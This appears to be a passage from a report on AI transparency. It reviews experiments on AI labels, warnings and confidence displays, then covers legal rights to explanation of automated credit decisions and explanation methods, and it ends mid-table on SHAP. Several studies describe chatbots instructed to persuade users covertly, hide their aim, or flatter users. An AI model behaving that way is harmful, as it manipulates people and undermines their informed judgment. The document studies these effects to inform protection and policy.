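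This reply is convincing for test results, because a buyer who would never run 25 cheating scenarios can look at Gray Swan's ranking, and so can the companies near the bottom of it. It is much weaker for the notice that a chatbot is AI, since every chatbot carries much the same notice and journalists have nothing to compare. Any benefit from such a notice has to come mainly from its effect on the person who sees it, so experiments on users are a fair test of whether it works.

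### Awareness, trust and correct reliance

These experiments measure several outcomes that people often confuse. Awareness means knowing that the other party is AI, or that it can make mistakes. Trust is how much people believe in the system. Correct reliance means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) divides failures of reliance into over-reliance, where someone follows advice that doesn't improve their answer, and under-reliance, where someone ignores advice that would have improved it.

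Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A customer who accepts every answer ends up with 30 wrong ones. After reading a warning, the customer rejects 20 answers but can't tell which are wrong, so about 14 of those are right and six are wrong. The customer is now more aware and less trusting, but still only about 70% of the answers they accept are right.

That caution might still help the customer if accepting a wrong answer leads to a €500 fee and rejecting a right one leads only to a phone call. But the customer is no better at judging the chatbot, and the same warning would do harm where rejecting a right answer is worse than accepting a wrong one.

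Many recent experiments instead measure persuasion, or how far a conversation moves someone's opinion. A notice that reduces persuasion protects people from a manipulative chatbot, but it could also make them dismiss a sound argument.

### Notices that the other party is AI

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a test of an AI label in late July 2026, days before Article 50 began to apply. In the test, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a campaign's chatbot, built on GPT-5.6, which argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, while another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it.

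Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference between the groups was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to +2, so the label can't have mattered much in this setting. It also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

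Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they didn't overlook it. The likelier reason is that they learned nothing new from it. In every group, 98–99% knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite earlier work in which AI labels on written messages didn't reduce persuasion. Because their participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat, the experiment couldn't test whether a label makes people leave a chat or never start one.

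*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for personal advice. The 2,610 participants talked with a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure, including trust.

An AI notice can have a large effect when people would otherwise assume they are dealing with a human. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an early sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which disclosing that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by more than 79%. That experiment predates today's chatbots, and customers may react less strongly now. The drop doesn't show that customers chose better. If the product and price were the same, learning that the seller was an AI may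 have justified asking more questions, but it was a poor reason to refuse a good offer.

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the discloser. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure lowered trust even among people who already suspected AI use. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), trust fell less among people with positive views of AI. These experiments concern trust in the people and organisations that use AI, so they are better evidence of why a company might not disclose its AI use than of whether users can spot a chatbot's errors. In a separate experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when the label said AI had made them, so the label can't have helped them judge quality.

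More detailed AI disclosures may encourage readers to check sources but also lower their trust. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 readers news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust. Both disclosures made readers check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. The result is tentative with only 40 participants, and readers who check more don't necessarily judge correctly.

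When it is already obvious that people are dealing with an AI, these results give little reason to expect the notice to help them calibrate their trust, which is what the European Commission hopes it will do. The notice is more likely to change behaviour in cases like Clara's restaurant call, where the AI sounds human.

### Warnings about persuasion and flattery

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions: the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants also found the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable, and they supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

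The 60 policies came from an earlier study in which persuasion was relatively strong, so the reduction in points would probably be smaller on other issues. A campaign that orders its chatbot to hide its purpose is unlikely to disclose that purpose honestly. The researchers therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and that auditors should be able to check them.

A general warning might help users even when the campaign running a chatbot is dishonest. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5. Before the chat, some participants read that language models make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or to present one side of an issue. This warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%),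 or by about two points on a 100-point scale when the results were pooled in points. In the Grok 4.5 experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points out of 100, an encouraging sign that the warning didn't simply turn people against AI. But every chatbot in these experiments really was set up to persuade. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist a chatbot that gives accurate information, a question they leave for future work.

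Notices and warnings may also help less outside the laboratory, because there may be less persuasion to prevent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant argued for or against a universal basic income when people's own conversations gave it an opportunity, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, it had changed their views little.

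Warnings about flattery have been less effective. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with an added statement about harm to relationships and well-being. Both versions lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust, but neither reliably made people less sure they were in the right or more willing to apologise and make amends.

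This is the clearest case of a warning that lowers trust without reducing a system's influence, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The intervals for the two warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so the warnings could still have a small but worthwhile benefit. The model is also old, although its instructions probably mattered more here than its ability.

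Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not change that feeling. It may also matter whether the chatbot disagrees with the user. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against what people already believed, so a warning gave people an excuse to keep their opinion. But someone who takes a flattery warning seriously has to give up a pleasant opinion of themselves.

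A warning can also be specific to what the chatbot is doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics. Participants who used it rated the AI's good intentions at 3.5 on average, against 5.0 in the control group, a large difference (0.84 standard deviations). Trust in AI in general fell in both groups by the end of the study, after everyone had learned the agent's real goal. An honest provider could therefore lose some trust because of a manipulative one.

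### Warnings that a chatbot can be wrong

Bo and colleagues tested the familiar reminder to verify what a chatbot writes. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made sure the advice was right about half the time. Some people saw the advice with a disclaimer at the end, others with uncertain words highlighted, and others saw advice that only implied the answer.

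The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. A higher ratio means people were better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
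| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly. Highlighting made people follow bad advice less often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, much as if they were rejecting advice at random.

The evidence that the disclaimer helped is weak, because it comes from two questions and participants' final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. When the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar, the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio. Everyone had to think about each question before seeing the advice, which may have made them more careful than someone who asks a chatbot straight away. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they correctly did so.

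A reminder to verify helps only if people verify well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, and over-reliance persisted.

Chatbots have also become less likely to include a medical disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to each model three times in early 2025 and looked for explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the model released in 2022, 12.4% from models released in 2023, 7.5% from those released in 2024 and 0.97% from those released in 2025.

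The first and last of those figures match the researchers' rates for individual models, and the first is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. That model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than "I am an AI". They also used the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any standing notice in a consumer app.

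The study's 2025 figure for medical images looks wrong. The reported rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the study's own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash range from 26.0% to 68.8%, depending on the type of image. A simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the decimal point in 1.05% may be misplaced. A fall to about 10% would still be substantial. All these models are now old, and the study counted disclaimers but did not test whether they helped anyone.

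### When a chatbot states how sure it is

A general disclaimer is the same for right and wrong answers. A statement of confidence could be more useful by pointing to the answers that need checking, if the system can identify them and people use the information.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people reading those answers. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the models' answers didn't convey.

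Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments of the answers improved.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across those experiments, when participants departed from the model's answer, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's would have been right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with, so the chain that Fung and colleagues describe failed at the action step. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the same problem. Confidence scores affected which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve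 their decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people.

Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people, but their main comparison uses only the 122 who read unmodified explanations. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Today's models would get many more of these questions right, but that alone doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot.

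On realistic factual questions, models' confidence signals still separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports published AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would require discarding more than half of the right ones. The confidence a model states to a user, such as "90% sure" in a chat, may be less reliable than its internal probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, including in four reasoning models.

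Labels don't have much effect on readers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants who saw an indication of confidence rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap didn't depend significantly on whether the answer was right.

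People were no better at spotting errors by themselves. In the same group, right answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, although one wrong answer recommended a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Warren and colleagues measured the impressions of participants who didn't have to act on the answer, so real reliance might differ.

People disagree about what a confidence figure means. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would be a reason for users to check less.

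More detailed displays can discourage checking too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Each group saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, shading on individual words, or no uncertainty display. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step searched the web less and opened fewer of the links, perhaps because the scores made the answer look already checked.

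Seeing a system make errors affects people much more than labels do. Once Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* likewise cites an experiment in which observed accuracy influenced people more than the system's stated confidence. Users of a real chatbot often never learn that an answer was wrong, so they can't rely on experience to correct their trust.

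### Repetition, children and companions

People may stop noticing a warning that appears every day. Bo and colleagues expect fixed disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, and suggest varying them or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect of disclosing a chatbot's purpose may fade. Their experiment did not test this, and neither did Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Each participant had only one conversation, which lasted two to six turns in the first study and eight in the second.

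These short conversations are weak evidence about companion chatbots, which people may use for months. New York's three-hourly reminders that a companion isn't human probably repeat what most adults already know. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, even the stronger warnings didn't make people feel less understood or cared for. But a reminder could work in another way, such as by interrupting a long session, and a single short chat can't show that.

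Most of these experiments recruited only adults, so their results may not hold for children, who might misunderstand a notice or be less sure what a chatbot is. Warren and colleagues interviewed three people aged 16 or 17. One, aged 17, took "100%" to mean that an answer was completely faithful to its source, but such an answer would repeat any errors in the source. He also said that a confidently stated wrong answer would probably make him stop using AI.

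## What explanation is a person owed for an automated decision?

A warning that an AI tool makes mistakes doesn't help a refused loan applicant, who never used the tool and needs reasons for the refusal. Suppose the scoring model put the applicant's chance of default at 14%, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%. Debts of €9,000 and only seven months at the current address raised the estimate most. But the debt figure is wrong, because the credit register never recorded the €5,000 the applicant repaid last spring. With the correct figure of €4,000, the model would have estimated 7% and recommended the loan. A useful explanation would reveal that error.

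### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still make such decisions when a contract with the person requires them, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether a company makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company must normally answer within a month, free of charge.

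Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, but recitals help courts interpret a law and aren't binding. In 2017, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR nevertheless created a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it didn't, because the legislators had removed that right from the binding text. On their reading, a company had to describe only how its system worked in general, which it could do before making a decision about anyone. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought the argument over the label was a distraction. They asked what information would be meaningful to someone trying to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later reasoned similarly.

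### When a score is already a decision

The Court first had to settle which company makes the decision when one calculates a score and another acts on it. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender had refused credit to a German consumer on the basis of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. He asked SCHUFA to disclose the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

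In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU treated SCHUFA's credit score as itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the consumer would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender made its decision without knowing how SCHUFA had reached the score. Michalsons, a South African law firm, reports that the CJEU then sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

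The ruling doesn't quite fit the refused loan, because the bank runs the vendor's model itself and a loan officer makes the decision. If the officer accepts nearly every recommendation, the applicant has a strong argument that the decision is automated in substance. European data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. If the officer reads the pay slips and rejects the model's recommendation one time in five, the bank can plausibly argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, and may then refuse to explain the logic. The applicant could still use the rest of Article 15 to get a copy of their personal data, including the score and the mistaken €9,000.

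### What counts as meaningful information

Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that SCHUFA left open how much a company must reveal. The answer came from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator had turned down an Austrian customer, known as CK, because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

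Austria's data protection authority granted CK's request for information about the logic behind the automated decision, and Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court ruled in a final decision that the company had infringed the GDPR. Vienna's city administration then declined to enforce that decision because, it said, the company had already told her enough. CK went to court again, and in February 2022 the Viennese court referred the matter to the CJEU, which ruled three years later.

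In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A company must give the person a concise and intelligible description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so a general leaflet about credit scoring isn't enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and the complexity of a model doesn't excuse the company from explaining this.

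The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough by itself. The applicant couldn't learn from the model's 20 weights that the bank had entered €9,000 for debt. Even if they were also given the inputs, most people couldn't work out which ones decided the outcome. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, says the explanation is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which most people couldn't do with a formula alone.

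As a more practical option, the judges suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "with debts of €4,000, we would have approved the loan". An applicant whose debts are in fact €4,000 would see at once that the decision used the wrong figure. The Court didn't make this form of explanation compulsory, so a bank can choose another. It also didn't say how to calculate such a statement, which matters because different methods can give different answers for the same refusal.

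### Trade secrets

Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that this can be a valid concern, but held that the company cannot decide the matter alone. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the company must disclose the supposed secret to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian provision had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes it as illegal under EU law.

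In the loan case, explaining the decision conflicts less with protecting the vendor's secrets than it seems to. The applicant's debts and address aren't the vendor's secrets. The 20 weights may well be, but the bank can name the facts that counted most without disclosing the weights. A single counterfactual also reveals very little about a model. A rival might be able to reconstruct the model from thousands of them, so there is reason to limit bulk requests, but this doesn't justify refusing one borrower an explanation.

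Delay is the harder problem, because nobody balances the interests until the applicant complains, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract as far as CK did. The bank may also have to get the supposedly secret material from the vendor. A bank that wants to answer within a month should secure access to it in the purchase contract.

### Has later reform changed the GDPR?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, didn't amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed separate GDPR changes in November 2025, which appear not to have become law. They would restate Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

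Another part of the proposal would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This part doesn't change the "meaningful information" wording, but a bank might claim that a rejected applicant is abusing the right by asking for the logic behind the decision to prepare a lawsuit. The Court's reasoning suggests otherwise, because it tied the explanation to the person's ability to challenge the decision.

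### What the AI Act adds

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the bank to tell the applicant about the model. The duty applies even if a listed high-risk system only helps to make the decision. Under the Act's recitals, the notice should also mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

The explanation itself comes from Article 86. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the Commission's online guide to the Act, sets these conditions:

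- A deployer took a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is on the Annex III list, which includes credit scoring, and is not in the category for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person asks the deployer, so an applicant would write to the bank, not the vendor. The last condition is fairly easy to meet because it depends on what the person "considers". Someone who suspects discrimination could rely on the right to equal treatment.

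A "clear and meaningful" explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Besides giving reasons, the bank would have to say whether the officer weighed the score with other factors or simply followed it. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the bank couldn't avoid this duty by pointing to the officer's involvement. The recitals narrow this somewhat by referring to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

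BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" in CK's case carries over to Article 86. This is convincing, since both provisions use the word to help people exercise their rights. BEUC also wants the explanation to let people detect breaches of the Act itself, such as biased data or missing human oversight. That is much more than Article 86's "the main elements of the decision", and a bank would have good grounds to resist it. But BEUC's request for a short deadline for reasoned refusals addresses a real omission, because Article 86 doesn't set a deadline for any kind of reply.

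Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply wherever the GDPR right to an explanation does, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme, describes it as overshadowed by the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a human played a real part in the decision. The Commission plans joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

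### Do these two articles apply yet?

Article 26(11) belongs to the part of the Act that the amendments postponed, so for credit scoring it applies from 2 December 2027.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the simplest reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments left the general date unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own. The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), also gave that date for Article 86, but it appeared before the amendments.

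A bank could argue that the right has no practical effect yet, because no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, when the postponed Article 6, which classifies the listed uses as high-risk, begins to apply. This argument isn't decisive, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which has no later application date.

The grace period for older models gives the bank a better argument. The exemption in the amended Article 111 refers to "this Regulation", not only to the postponed duties, and it covers the models' operators, who include deployers. Read literally, it puts every scoring model now in use outside Article 86, many of them permanently.

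The applicant could reply that the grace period was meant for companies selling existing models, and that a bank can explain a loan refusal without technical standards or a national authority. This is a reasonable account of the purpose, but the article is worded broadly and the bank probably has the stronger case on the text, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may mean that borrowers don't need to wait for that. It applies from 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. But a directive generally binds banks only through national law, so borrowers may have to wait longer in countries that are late to pass one. When a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, the consumer can ask for a human to explain the assessment clearly, hear their view and review the refusal. The bank must also mention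 the automated processing when it refuses the loan. The directive gives this applicant most of what Articles 26(11) and 86 would, and it applies even though the officer was involved.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for every refusal, whether or not they used a model. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

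Under the same commentary, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". The notice also needn't give the figures behind the reasons, so our applicant would read "amount of existing debts" and might well assume that the bank had the right amount.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes up for part of this. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The applicant would find the mistake there, but only after requesting the report, which many people don't do.

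The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on complex models. In 2022, it said that a lender can't use a model so opaque that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In 2023, it added that lenders can't just choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else. The bureau has since withdrawn dozens of older guidance documents and reduced its enforcement, so it may not enforce either point. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted, and applicants can sue over it for their actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

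### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. People can ask for the purpose, the logic and the outcome in their own case, and can often opt out. Businesses may withhold trade secrets. In the EU, an authority or court weighs such claims, but California's rules have no equivalent.

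The rules list lending among the significant decisions, but they would give our applicant little help because the California privacy statute behind them exempts personal information that is subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act covers what a bank collects from someone seeking a personal loan. It probably doesn't cover what a baker provides when she applies for a business loan in her own name, so she could use the rules. Someone rejected by a landlord or an employer could use them too.

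Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. If a high-risk AI system was a substantial factor in an adverse decision, such as one about a loan or a job, the company would have had to state the reasons, how far the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data. People could have corrected the data and appealed the decision. After pressure from business, the legislature delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it.

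The legislature then appears to have replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower statute (SB 26-189) that starts on 1 January 2027. The new version drops the impact assessments and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It still requires a plain description of an adverse decision and of the technology's role, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review. As under the 2024 law, only the attorney general can enforce it.

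### The answers the applicant would get

The table shows what the bank might write under each law. The European rows are for an applicant who lives in the EU, and the American rows are for the same refusal in the United States.

| Law | Does it apply to this loan? | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, if the decision was automated in substance | "We used the 20 facts on the attached list. The model estimated a 14% chance of default, and our limit is 8%. Your debts (€9,000) and your time at your address (seven months) raised the estimate most. With debts of €4,000, it would have been 7%." |
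| Consumer Credit Directive | From 20 November 2026, through national law | "We assessed you partly by automated means." On request: "An employee will explain the assessment, listen to your view and review the refusal." |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | From 2 December 2027, but not for older models with an unchanged design | "We use a high-risk AI system to help decide on personal loans. You can ask for an explanation." |
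| AI Act, Article 86 | Disputed | "The model recommended refusal. Our officer also read your pay slips but gave the score the most weight. The main elements were your debts and your short time at your address." |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | "Amount of existing debts. Length of residence." |
| California's decision rules | Probably not for a personal loan | None |
| Colorado's new law | From 1 January 2027 | "A scoring model recommended refusal, mainly because of your debts and length of residence. You can correct your data and ask for a human review." |

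Only the GDPR answer shows the wrong figure without a further request, and it does so through the attached list and the numbers in brackets. A bank that named the two factors but left out their values would tell the applicant hardly more than the American notice does. It would also arguably fail the Court's test, because the applicant couldn't check data they hadn't been shown.

Once the applicant has found the mistake, the GDPR entitles them to have it corrected. Correcting the record doesn't by itself reopen the decision or oblige the bank to lend. The applicant should therefore request a review, under Article 22 or the Consumer Credit Directive, in the same letter that asks for the correction. American federal law gives no comparable right to a review, so an applicant there would have the credit agency correct the error and then apply again.

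Suppose instead that the debts really were €9,000. The applicant could still contest the weight the bank gave to the short stay at the address, for example because they had moved across the city for a promotion. A human reviewer can take the reason for the move into account, which a model can't do if its only information about the stay is "seven months". The applicant might also suspect that the factor works against recent migrants as a group. One person's explanation can't establish that, because the evidence is in the results for thousands of other applicants, but it can be a starting point for a complaint to an equality body.

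Changing one's behaviour is the least certain use of an explanation. If the bank says that two years at the address would have been enough, the applicant has to wait another 17 months. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old who learns that she needs $10,000 more in her account. She saves $5,000 a year and returns at 34, but in a complex model the change in her age alone can mean that the extra $10,000 is no longer enough. The vendor in our example also refits its model every January, so the bank will be using a newer version by the time its applicant returns. None of these laws clearly requires the bank to honour its earlier answer or to say how long that answer will remain valid.

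## What do explanation methods show, and when do they mislead?

Before the bank can tell the applicant that debts of €4,000 would have brought the estimate down to 7%, someone has to work out how the model behaves. If the model is simple, staff can see this by inspecting it. If it is complex, they need an explanation method, which is a second calculation that probes the model from outside. That calculation can mislead people even when the software works as designed and everyone involved is honest.

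### Models that people can read

The simplest readable model is the traditional scorecard, which gives each fact a fixed weight. A generalised additive model replaces the weights with curves, so debt might barely matter up to €5,000 and count heavily beyond that. Each fact still contributes separately, and a patient reader could look at all 20 curves.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's debts exceed €8,000. A tree three questions deep has at most eight results and fits on a page. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 results, too many to take in at once, but a reader can still follow a single decision because it depends on no more than ten questions.

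The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models rather than try to explain opaque ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) says explanation methods are attractive because they work with any model, so nobody has to sacrifice accuracy. A bank can test how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by training both kinds on its own records. If the complex model has an AUC of 0.80 and the readable one, a scorecard, has 0.79, the bank loses very little by choosing the scorecard.

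A readable model isn't necessarily a good one. Anyone can see from a credit scorecard how many points an applicant loses for a short stay at an address, but judging whether that deduction is justified requires evidence of how past borrowers behaved, which the scorecard doesn't contain.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the result. If x is an applicant's file, the software searches for the smallest change v for which the model produces a different decision for x + v than for x.

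Which change counts as smallest depends on the units. The bank would have approved our applicant if the debts had been €5,000 lower, or if the applicant had lived at the current address for 17 more months. If the software measures debt in thousands of euros and time in months, the changes have sizes 5 and 17, so it reports the debt. If it uses hundreds of euros and years, the sizes are 50 and 1.4, so it reports the address. Both explanations are true, but only the first would help the applicant discover the incorrect figure in the credit register. If the bank gives several counterfactuals, it is less likely to leave out the useful one.

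A counterfactual also identifies changes that would lead to a different decision, but not how to make them. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) distinguishes a counterfactual from recourse, which is advice that works when someone acts on it. Suppose the applicant pays off the debts by taking a better job in another city. Their time at their current address then resets to zero, and the model may refuse the loan for that reason. To give sound advice, the bank has to know how one change in a person's life causes others, and it can't learn that from the model.

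### How SHAP divides up a result

SHAP is the most common feature attribution method. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, using a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Take a model with only two inputs, income and debt. On average it gives people a 0.50 probability of approval, but it gives one applicant 0.10. SHAP divides this fall of 0.40 between the two inputs. To do so, it needs the average output for each combination of known inputs:

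| What the model knows about the applicant | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.50 |
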